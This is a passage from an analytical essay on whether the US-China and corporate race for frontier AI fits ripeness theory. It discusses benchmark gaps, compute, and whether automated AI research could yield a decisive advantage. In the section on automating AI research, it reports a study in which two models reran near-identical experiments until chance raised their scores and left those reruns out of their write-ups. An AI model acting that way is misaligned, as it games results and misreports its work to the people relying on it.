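# Is the competition over frontier AI a stalemate?

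## Ripeness theory and the competition over frontier AI

Ripeness theory, which comes from the study of war and diplomacy, tries to explain when the parties to a conflict become willing to negotiate. The political scientist I. William Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, holds that rivals start serious negotiations only when each believes that it cannot win and that continuing the conflict hurts it. The competition over frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building their successors) is an awkward case for the theory, because some of the people who direct it expect whoever first reaches very advanced AI to gain an advantage that nobody else can make up. If rivals believe they can get there first, Zartman's account implies that they will not yet negotiate seriously.

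On a pessimistic view, the competitors will keep racing, and any talks they hold in the meantime will be for show. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a commentary along these lines, in which the advantage of moving first turns a stalemate "into a sprint". That may be right, but it depends on what counts as a stalemate, what the competitors actually believe, and whether a theory about wars applies to a contest without armed conflict.

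### What makes a conflict ripe

Zartman explains settlements by their timing, while much of the work on negotiation looks for the right compromise. In his view, parties settle when they have run out of ways to get what they want on their own and find themselves in a painful predicament. They then take up proposals that have often been around for years. His first proposition is that ripeness is a necessary but not sufficient condition for opening negotiations, with or without a mediator.

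Ripeness is necessary for a real negotiation but not sufficient, so a ripe conflict can continue until one of the parties or a mediator acts on the opportunity, and sometimes nobody does. Even a well-drafted proposal cannot start a real negotiation before the conflict is ripe. An AI treaty with technically sound limits and inspections could therefore attract no signatories while one competitor expected to win.

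The second proposition defines a conflict as ripe when the parties perceive both a mutually hurting stalemate and a way out. A mutually hurting stalemate is a deadlock that both sides perceive as painful and that neither believes it can win by escalating. A way out is each side's sense that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other is willing to look for one. The pain need not be equal or have the same cause on both sides, and neither side needs to have a particular settlement in mind.

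Deadlock alone does not make a conflict ripe for negotiation. *Ripeness revisited*, a later chapter in which Zartman restated the theory, describes a "soft, stable, self-serving stalemate" that the parties can live with, because it leaves the future open and forces no risky decision on them. Two evenly matched competitors in a growing market could stay in such a stalemate for years. A side that is suffering but still expects to win also has good reason to hold on, so pain without deadlock is not enough either.

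Ripeness theory assumes that parties weigh the harms and benefits of their options, and look for a better course when the current one is painful. Zartman describes this in game theory as a shift, in the parties' minds, from a prisoner's dilemma to a game of chicken. In both games, each side can press on or hold back. Each side most prefers to press on while the other holds back, and its second choice is mutual restraint. The games differ in their worst outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, the worst outcome is to hold back alone, so each side presses on whatever the other does. In chicken, it is for both to press on, like two drivers who refuse to swerve, so a side that is sure the other will press on would rather yield. Chicken fits the "hurting" part of a hurting stalemate better than the "stalemate" part, because a driver can still hope to win by getting the other to swerve first, and the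 definition of a hurting stalemate rules out that hope.

Zartman compares the stalemate to a plateau, flat ground that stretches on without relief, and a catastrophe to a precipice, where things suddenly and predictably get worse. A catastrophe that lies ahead, or that the parties have just escaped, gives them a deadline or a lesson. He thinks a stalemate is best accompanied by a catastrophe, but his definition doesn't require one, so a stalemate alone can be enough.

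Zartman also describes a changing balance, in which the stronger side is losing its advantage, the weaker side is gaining, and both find the change painful. Richard Holbrooke, who led the American mediation in Bosnia, made a similar point by comparing the right moment to a tennis serve, which should be hit when the ball hangs still at the top of the toss. In October 1995 he judged that the battlefield was at or near that point, and his team told the Bosnian president that his side had probably taken as much ground as it could. A changing balance fits a technology race better than a static deadlock does, because leads in technology grow and shrink. But while a leader whose advantage is shrinking has cause for alarm, a rival that is catching up may feel hope rather than pain, and so have a reason to wait.

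The third proposition is that a hurting stalemate has objective and subjective elements, but only the subjective ones are necessary and sufficient. A stalemate exists once the parties believe they are in one, even on flimsy grounds, and not before, even if the deadlock is obvious to everyone else. Part of Zartman's reason is that calling a situation a stalemate predicts that nobody will be able to break out, and present facts bear on that prediction only once the parties accept them. A chart of AI capabilities is therefore not enough by itself to establish whether the competition is ripe. That also requires knowing what the competitors say about their own pain and prospects, which is the subject of his fourth proposition.

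### El Salvador after November 1989

In El Salvador's civil war, a government with American military aid fought the left-wing guerrillas of the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN). The war lasted twelve years and killed about 75,000 people, by the United Nations' count. The two sides met twice in the autumn of 1989. Montgomery, in *Getting to Peace in El Salvador*, recounts that in September the FMLN proposed to end the war by 30 January 1990. In October the government, which thought the guerrillas were no longer a serious threat, demanded their unconditional surrender. The guerrillas concluded that the government was not negotiating seriously, but they were hardly more sincere themselves. The Christian Science Monitor's *Crisis for Cristiani* reported that they had been planning a nationwide offensive for months, including the weeks of the talks.

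They launched it on 11 November. According to Envío, a Central American magazine, their main aim was to make the government negotiate, rather than to take power themselves. Fighters entered the capital and other cities but failed to dislodge the government, and no popular uprising followed. But the army had shown the country's elites that it could not protect them. Álvaro de Soto, who became the UN's mediator, later wrote that "neither side could defeat the other," in a passage that Zartman reproduces. At the end of January 1990, President Alfredo Cristiani asked the UN to mediate. The parties agreed in April to open formal talks and made peace in January 1992.

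De Soto wrote *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, a guide for mediators on how to tell when a conflict is ripe, with Zartman, so he is not an independent witness for the theory. In *Lessons from El Salvador for a World in Turmoil*, Frazer (2025) found a less tidy story in the archives and in conversations with people who took part. The FMLN took the offensive as proof that the army could not beat it, while others, especially in the army, took the offensive's failure to topple the government as proof that the army could win. The two sides agreed that the time was ripe only after de Soto had spent December and January in dialogue with them.

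Some officers took longer to accept the stalemate. Early in 1990 the American general Maxwell Thurman told Congress that the Salvadoran army could not defeat the guerrillas. The Los Angeles Times editorial *The General Lays It on the Line* remarked that only the Salvadoran commanders had not accepted the stalemate, and that they still thought they could win. The same battle had made some people surer of victory and convinced others that it was out of reach, as one would expect if a stalemate depends on how people perceive it.

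### Serious talks and tactical ones

The meetings of autumn 1989 were negotiations in the ordinary sense, and they took place before the conflict was ripe. Zartman accounts for such cases by distinguishing tactical talks from serious ones. In tactical talks, a party negotiates to rest and rearm, or to appease outsiders, without seeking a joint outcome. His propositions cover only serious talks. Without this distinction, the first proposition would be false, because enemies often talk before a conflict is ripe.

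If researchers class every failed meeting as tactical afterwards, no fact could refute the theory. Several critics have accused Zartman of circular reasoning, and he replies that researchers can look for a stalemate and a way out without knowing how the talks ended. That is a fair defence of the word "ripe" but a weaker defence of "serious", since he concedes that motives are hard to judge at the outset and that negotiators themselves may not be able to tell their true motives from false ones.

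A usable test would look at what each party offers. A party that negotiates seriously offers to give up something it believes could help it win. The October 1989 demand for unconditional surrender instead required the guerrillas to accept defeat.

### The competitors and the prize

The competitors in frontier AI are the United States, China and a small group of companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are at or near the frontier in the United States, and DeepSeek is among their Chinese rivals. The companies build the models, while the governments control exports and armed force, and only governments can sign treaties. The American companies also compete with one another, so a settlement between the two governments would not end the competition by itself.

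Zartman wrote the second proposition for two parties, but the competition over frontier AI has more. His original definition also included a valid spokesman for each side, and he still thinks productive talks need leaders who can deliver their own side's compliance. In AI, a government meets that condition only to the extent that it can bind its companies.

Observers disagree about who is ahead and by how much. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed", that models from the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was ahead by 2.7%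 in March 2026. A lag of some months is compatible with a small difference in scores, but the two accounts contradict each other on whether China has ever led. American officials could therefore see their country's lead as unbroken or as slipping away, depending on which index they trust.

Companies competing over frontier AI want customers and revenue, and states want economic and military strength. A larger prize is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive work. If AI systems come to do the research that improves AI (recursive self-improvement), a small lead might grow into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. The contest would then be winner-take-all. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the stakes this way in September 2026, saying that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing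 else would matter" and there would be "no day after tomorrow" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

The Trump administration called its AI action plan "Winning the AI Race", but *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) disputes that there is a single finish line and a single victor, arguing that the two countries are not converging on the same path to leadership. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. This is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe in private. But if only Washington believes in a finish line, the hope of total victory that stands in the way of serious negotiation is mainly American, and any obstacle on the Chinese side must be something else.

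The US and Chinese governments are already talking. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that they also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. The dialogue was to share testing methods and create a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to Bessent's account as summarised in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November, in Shenzhen, the presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Washington had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before they met, according to BigGo Finance's *US,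 China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

An alert line is weak evidence of seriousness if seriousness is judged by what a party gives up. Both sides can sincerely promise to warn each other of an accident and still keep racing, since the promise doesn't reduce either side's chance of winning. Trump's remarks in September support this view. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Zartman uses the term "agreeing formula" for a modest settlement that contains a conflict without resolving the underlying dispute. *Ripeness revisited* warns that such agreements tend to collapse once a party thinks it can break the stalemate.

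### From war to a technology race

Zartman worked from violent conflicts such as those in Angola, Zimbabwe and Bosnia, so applying his theory to a technology race needs an argument. The best one starts from the definition, which does not mention violence. He writes that a hurting stalemate can come early or late in a conflict, and gives the example of South Africa, where both sides negotiated between 1990 and 1994 because they saw a catastrophe coming, not because of present casualties. Competitors who feared where the AI race was heading could reason the same way. The comparison of costs and benefits behind the theory is also not unique to soldiers.

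Yet South Africa had been through decades of conflict by 1990, and Zartman is doubtful about early settlements. In prominent conflicts, the parties usually struggle for a long time before they perceive a stalemate, and he knows of few if any studies of early settlement. He reaches the uncomfortable conclusion that preventive diplomacy is unpromising and that ripening a conflict may require escalating it until it hurts the parties. In El Salvador, both sides survived the fighting of November 1989 and could act on what they learned from it. If frontier AI can give one side a decisive advantage, as some believe, the event that shows who has won the race may also end the loser's chance to bargain.

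In ripeness theory, combat also measures the parties' strength, as *Ripeness revisited* notes, and fighting to a draw establishes the rough equality that helps them negotiate. Nothing in the AI race clearly does this. Benchmarks and sales figures measure current models but are a poor guide to who would reach superintelligence first, so a competitor that is behind today can keep believing it will win, with no battle to prove it wrong.

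Rebels can also use fighting to bargain, by offering to stop in exchange for concessions. The nearest equivalent in AI is to offer restraint, such as a promise to train less capable models or to train them later. The front-runner could offer the most restraint, but it has the least reason to do so while it expects to win.

Zartman allows that a few negotiations, including the Madrid peace process on the Middle East, began without a hurting stalemate, because an attractive outcome drew the parties in. If so, calling a stalemate "necessary" is slightly too strong, and AI rivals might negotiate to gain some benefit that they could only have together. But he found very few such cases, and a competitor who expects to win everything will see little value in a share.

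## What "no way to win" means in a race

One of Zartman's examples of a stalemate is the fighting in southern Angola in 1987 and 1988 between South African forces and Angola's Cuban allies. Both sides escalated, the battles ended in a draw, and the American mediator Chester Crocker wrote that the last clashes had confirmed "a precarious military stalemate". Competitors in a technology race escalate by spending more and building better systems. If two of them are evenly matched, they may be stuck, or one may be about to pull ahead, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

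### Conditions that resemble a stalemate

Parity means that competitors are equally capable at a given moment. Two companies that get the same score on every benchmark are at parity, but they aren't in a stalemate if each expects its next model to be the breakthrough that wins the contest. A stalemate can also occur without parity, as it did in El Salvador between guerrillas and a state army.

A stable lead is a gap that neither grows nor shrinks. A laggard that has stayed seven months behind for three years, however much it spent, may well conclude that it cannot overtake the front-runner. The front-runner normally has no reason to be pessimistic, so the stalemate is one-sided. But if the front-runner wants enough of an advantage to dictate terms, and seven months is too short for that, then it also fails if its lead never widens. A stable lead could become a stalemate if both sides came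 to believe that it was permanent and too small to be decisive.

In an arms race, competitors may spend heavily and only stay level. Two companies that double their spending every year and end every year tied have both the pain and the lack of progress of a hurting stalemate, so this is the nearest of these conditions to one. A company may be in a stalemate if it has given up on winning and spends only because it would lose if it stopped alone, but not if it still hopes to pull ahead next year. A company that has given up has no way out because it has no assurance that its rival would stop too. Past spending can also keep a company going. Zartman, drawing on research into how people treat losses, notes that sunk costs tend to push parties into damaging deadlocks.

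Mutual vulnerability means that each side can do unacceptable harm to the other, whatever the other does. For much of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each have destroyed the other even after suffering a first strike. Neither could expect to win a nuclear war, but both still hoped to gain an edge, and they competed for better missiles, allies and technology for decades. Mutual vulnerability also hurt less than a war does, because governments can live for a long time with a threat that nobody carries out.

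### How much optimism a deal can survive

In all of these cases, the competitors' own estimates of their chances matter more than the distance between them. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Political scientists call this mutual optimism, meaning that the rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), treated war as a failed bargain between parties who would both be better off settling. His approach can be used to calculate how much optimism would prevent a settlement.

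Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth V. The first gives itself a probability p1 of winning and expects the contest to cost it c1, so it expects to come out with p1V − c1. The second expects p2V − c2. Neither will accept a share of the prize worth less than it expects to get by competing. A split that both prefer can therefore exist only if these two minimum demands fit inside the prize, which means that (p1 + p2)V − (c1 + c2) is no more than V. Rearranged, the condition is:

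(p1 + p2 − 1)V ≤ c1 + c2

The left side is the amount by which the total the rivals hope to win exceeds the prize, and the right side is what they would save by not competing. A deal is possible only if the right side is at least as large as the left.

If two rivals each think they have a 70% chance of winning a prize worth 100, each expects 70 before costs. Their expectations add up to 140, so they can agree to split the prize only if the contest would cost them at least 40 combined. If it would cost each of them 10, each will demand at least 60, and no split will work. If it would cost each of them 20, each will accept 50, so an even split is the only possible deal. At 25 each, they will accept as little as 45, which leaves a little room to bargain.

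| Chance each side gives itself | Sum | Joint costs needed for a deal (V = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 10% | None |
| 90% and 10% | 100% | None |
| 60% and 60% | 120% | 20 |
| 70% and 70% | 140% | 40 |
| 90% and 90% | 180% | 80 |

On this scale, "no way to win" is a matter of degree. A stalemate in Zartman's sense is close to the first row, where both sides have almost given up on victory. Few real rivals are that pessimistic, but those who are more hopeful can still have room for a deal if the contest hurts them enough.

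A deal can be possible before the conflict is ripe. In the second row, the rivals agree about who will probably win, so there is room for a deal whatever the level of costs, but the front-runner would take nearly everything and would see no stalemate. The condition for a deal also depends only on the sum of the costs, so it can be met even if one side bears none of them. In the 70% example, a rival that bore the whole cost of 40 would settle for 30, and one that bore none of it would take the remaining 70. Zartman requires both sides to be hurting because he is explaining when they start looking for a deal, which a side that isn't hurting may never do.

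A larger prize makes a deal harder to reach. With joint costs of 40 and a prize of 100, a deal is possible as long as neither side puts its chances above 70%. If the prize is 1,000 at the same costs, the limit falls to 52%. An official who believes, as Bessent said, that nothing else would matter if China pulled away is in effect valuing the prize very highly. Even a slight disagreement about the odds would then rule out a deal, unless the expected costs of racing were also enormous.

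Adding more competitors makes the problem worse, even if each thinks it will probably lose. If five companies each give themselves a 30% chance of winning, their estimates add up to 150%. With a prize of 100, their combined costs would have to reach 50 before any division of the prize could satisfy them all.

Fearon did not think mutual optimism was a sufficient explanation, because rational rivals who compared their evidence should move towards the same estimate. He argued that rivals fail to do this because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Both conditions are common in AI. A company knows how its own unfinished models are doing but not how its rivals' are, and a company that is raising money has good reason to sound confident. Fearon added that rivals may also fail to settle because they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain or cannot divide the prize. Companies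 could share revenue or access to a model, but it is much harder to see how two states could share a decisive advantage over each other.

The condition also assumes that the prize is fixed, which Babic and Wong (2026) dispute in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. They point out that one country can use an AI model without stopping another from using it, and that anyone can run DeepSeek's models on their own machines. They prefer to describe the contest as a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can each catch a rabbit alone but can catch a stag only together. Any extra value created by cooperation counts towards a deal, just as saved costs do. In the 70% example, rivals with joint costs of 20 could settle if working together was worth another 20. Babic and Wong's argument is convincing for commercial uses and accident prevention, but weaker for military power, because a military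 capability gives an advantage over a rival only while the rival lacks it.

### Leads among the American companies

Among the top American companies, the evidence about who is ahead changes from month to month.

In late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined scale. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with an older Anthropic model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called this the closest Gemini had been to the frontier since February. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

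Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead is worth about four months of average progress. Anthropic held that lead for less than four months. By 17 November OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) listed the two models together at the top of the index. Google's score of 166 was eight points below the record, or about seven months behind at the average pace, but Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, so the gap may be smaller now.

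Even the ranking of the leading models depends on the task. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall and in mathematics, but three points behind it in software engineering. The pattern recurred with the next generation, when Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of 206 tasks in 11 fields but judged it bad at software engineering.

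Epoch AI now also estimates how likely one model is to be better than another. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. This figure compares two finished models and doesn't predict how the race will end, so it shouldn't be read as p1. It also comes from a single observer, whose estimates for the two sides must add up to 100%. Mutual optimism can appear only when each company makes its own estimate.

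OpenAI and Anthropic are thus close to parity, with Google near them. But this doesn't look like blockage, because a company that releases a better model does gain the lead, for a week or for a few months, whereas in Angola both sides escalated and neither gained. A director at OpenAI or Anthropic could reasonably see each change of leader as evidence that the next one might last. Fable 5.2 scored above the recent trend, which an optimist might take as a sign that AI has begun to speed up AI research, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is just one data point.

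The same record also supports a gloomier view. If the two companies keep trading the lead while their costs climb, they are in the arms race described above, and each may eventually conclude that no release will ever give it a lead the other can't close. A few months of this is too little evidence to justify that conclusion, and someone who expects the race to end with a winner will reject it.

### The lag between China and the United States

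Estimates of the gap between the two countries in months leave quite a different impression from estimates in percentages. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, in fields from cybersecurity to mathematics, and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. In July CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, in December 2025.

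On 16 July, after those two releases, the Chinese company Moonshot brought out Kimi K3, a model that seemed to upset the estimates. It beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took its title from that result. Only ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

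On cyber capabilities, at least, the headline went too far. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never turned one into full control over the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached 28.5. These tests were preliminary and covered a single field, and the two institutes did not estimate the gap in months. They do show that a model can match the frontier in one skill and fall well short of it in another.

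The percentages suggest that China has nearly caught up. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 10% to 15% over most of the preceding year, 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%.

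However, a small percentage difference can represent a long delay. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI and its successor GPT-5.5 scored 158. That improvement of about 5% took OpenAI more than eight months. A gap of 3% or 6% on some other scale could also represent half a year of work. For a race, the delay is the better measure. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, defines the gap as the time one country takes to develop the same capabilities as another, and cares about it because it affects "who controls the future".

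The evidence on whether China is reducing its lag, measured in months, is mixed. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The most recent estimate is longer. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, and blamed export controls, China's immature chip technology and an American crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. These figures all fall within the range of four to 14 months that Epoch AI has recorded since 2023. The lag has fluctuated within that range, and it is not yet clear that it is heading towards zero.

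Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the lag of these models is closely related to China's. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026. Mantell and Stewart reported that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months by October. Half a year can matter less than it sounds. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Much of what a front-runner can do today will be available to everyone, including its rivals, within a year, so a front-runner that hopes to win outright must use its lead quickly or widen it.

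A shrinking gap might not bring the two countries closer to a stalemate. Zartman raises the same problem about the civil war in Burundi, where the military balance was shifting fast. He writes that researchers would need to find out whether the shift had made the parties feel stuck or had strengthened someone's belief in a decisive victory. A Chinese official who saw the gap with the United States fall from 15% to 3% could easily come to believe in victory.

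### The gap in computing power

The gap in computing power is far larger than the gap between the models. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that Horinger had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

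The world's largest site had about 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024, and the record has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. That puts Horinger a little over two years behind. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 by early 2028. The record passed that size between September 2024 and February 2025, so Horinger would then be at least three years behind. This is only one site, and Chinese companies may train their models elsewhere, but it gives an idea of how fast the gap is growing.

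Huawei cannot easily make up the difference, because it lacks both fast memory and efficient chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, to fall from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But over the same period, the computing Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory is due to rise from nearly three times Huawei's figure to nine times. Nvidia's total advantage, the product of the two, would shrink from about 200-fold to a still large 100-fold or so.

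For a Chinese company, the shortage of computing power is the clearest evidence of blockage in the competition, since more computing power is the obvious way to escalate. Yet the shortage depends partly on American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that exports of three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies therefore have a reason to wait, because Washington might loosen its restrictions. They can also try to get more out of each chip. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts consider it an open question whether that approach or the American one will do better.

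The American side faces no such barrier. If officials in Washington believed that victory was out of reach, the most plausible reason would be how small a lead their advantage in computing power has produced. The United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China since 2022, yet its models have led by an average of only seven months. An American official could infer that even an overwhelming advantage in chips produces a short lead that never becomes decisive. But the official could also argue that computing power will matter much more once AI systems do most of the research, and present measurements can't settle whether it will.

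## Decisive strategic advantage: what a state could win and whether rivals could stop it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a strategic advantage decisive if it was "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses his definition and argues that AI development is a race only if the prize is a decisive strategic advantage, because a race needs a finish line, which economic growth lacks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work.

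Bostrom's standard is very high. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States had the world's largest economy and only atomic bombs, but still could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. A state that led in AI could likewise become much richer and stronger than its rivals without being able to dominate them.

The argument that AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage has four steps. First, AI systems take over the research that improves AI, so progress speeds up. Second, the state that reaches this point first turns a small lead into a large one. Third, it converts that lead into wealth and military power. Fourth, it uses that power before its rivals can catch up or intervene. The conclusion depends on all four steps, so someone who gave each a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of the whole sequence at about 24%. A state could still keep racing at those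 odds if it placed enough value on winning or was sufficiently afraid of a rival's victory.

### Automating AI research

The leading AI companies are aiming for recursive self-improvement, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The most detailed evidence on how close they are comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

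The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz still took the assessment very seriously, writing in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

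A pseudonymous blogger offered a more ordinary explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that reasoning was the cause there too, a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support, since it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. If nostalgebraist is right, each company has had one large speed-up, and neither shows that AI is accelerating its own development.

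OpenAI's figures on pretraining raise the same problem. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how poor its predictions are. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, using the company's tests of those models on a fixed sample of its own code. On the scale they used, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

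The change might reflect AI speeding up research, but in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another pseudonymous writer argued that OpenAI was catching up after a delay. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of human research and a stock of unused computing power within a few months. The figures fit this account, since pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Loss also doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

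In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI researchers Owen and Bye (2026) directly tested whether AI could make a research discovery. They gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a training method. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the researchers allowed for slower training and excluded improvements that broke the rules. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them better scores, and their write-ups omitted or barely mentioned the reruns.

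Two newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training did not fully match it either, which suggests that models have trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out. This was only one task, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* offers similar evidence from two case studies. Agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers and completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

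Anthropic could be working twice as fast even with AI that still fails at open-ended research. Researchers spend much of their week writing code, running experiments and fixing faults, and AI that does this work well gives them more time to decide what to try. Recursive self-improvement requires more capable AI, because people eventually become the slowest part of the process and AI then has to make those decisions too.

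### From a small lead to a large one

Faster research doesn't automatically give the front-runner a longer lead. Suppose the front-runner is seven months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to double its pace. Over the next seven months, it makes as much progress as it used to make in 14, while the laggard reaches the point where the front-runner sped up. If the laggard then doubles its own pace, the gap stops growing. Closing that gap would have taken the laggard 14 months at its old pace, but now takes seven.

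In this example, a single speed-up doubles the gap in capability but leaves the delay unchanged. The front-runner's lead in capability keeps growing only if its pace keeps rising. If progress became ten times as fast as it is now, a seven-month delay would equal nearly six years of progress at today's rate. Whether a short lead could be decisive therefore depends mostly on how much AI can improve during it.

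Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single improvement would be enough for a decisive advantage. They imagine a series of capability levels and argue that level 30 might defeat level 15 but not level 29. They also cite research suggesting that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it, partly because a laggard can train its models on a stronger model's outputs. The front-runner would have to be exceptionally far ahead and stop its rivals from using what it had learned.

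The leading state would also have to protect its models from theft. AI companies are generally thought to reach the second or third level of a five-level security scale, whose top level can withstand the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. A state that stole a finished model could remove much of the lead at once if it had the skill and computing power to run and improve the model.

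The competition between OpenAI and Anthropic may show what happens when rivals speed up at different times. In nostalgebraist's account, faster progress put OpenAI ahead of everyone for about a year, until Anthropic also sped up and caught it. But OpenAI had not automated its research, and a company that had fully automated its own might be harder to catch. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that such rapid progress could cause the front-runner to lose control of its own systems, and with it the advantage.

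### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought asked whether a lead in AI could make one country's economy larger than all the others combined. Such a country could gain enormous power without conquering anyone.

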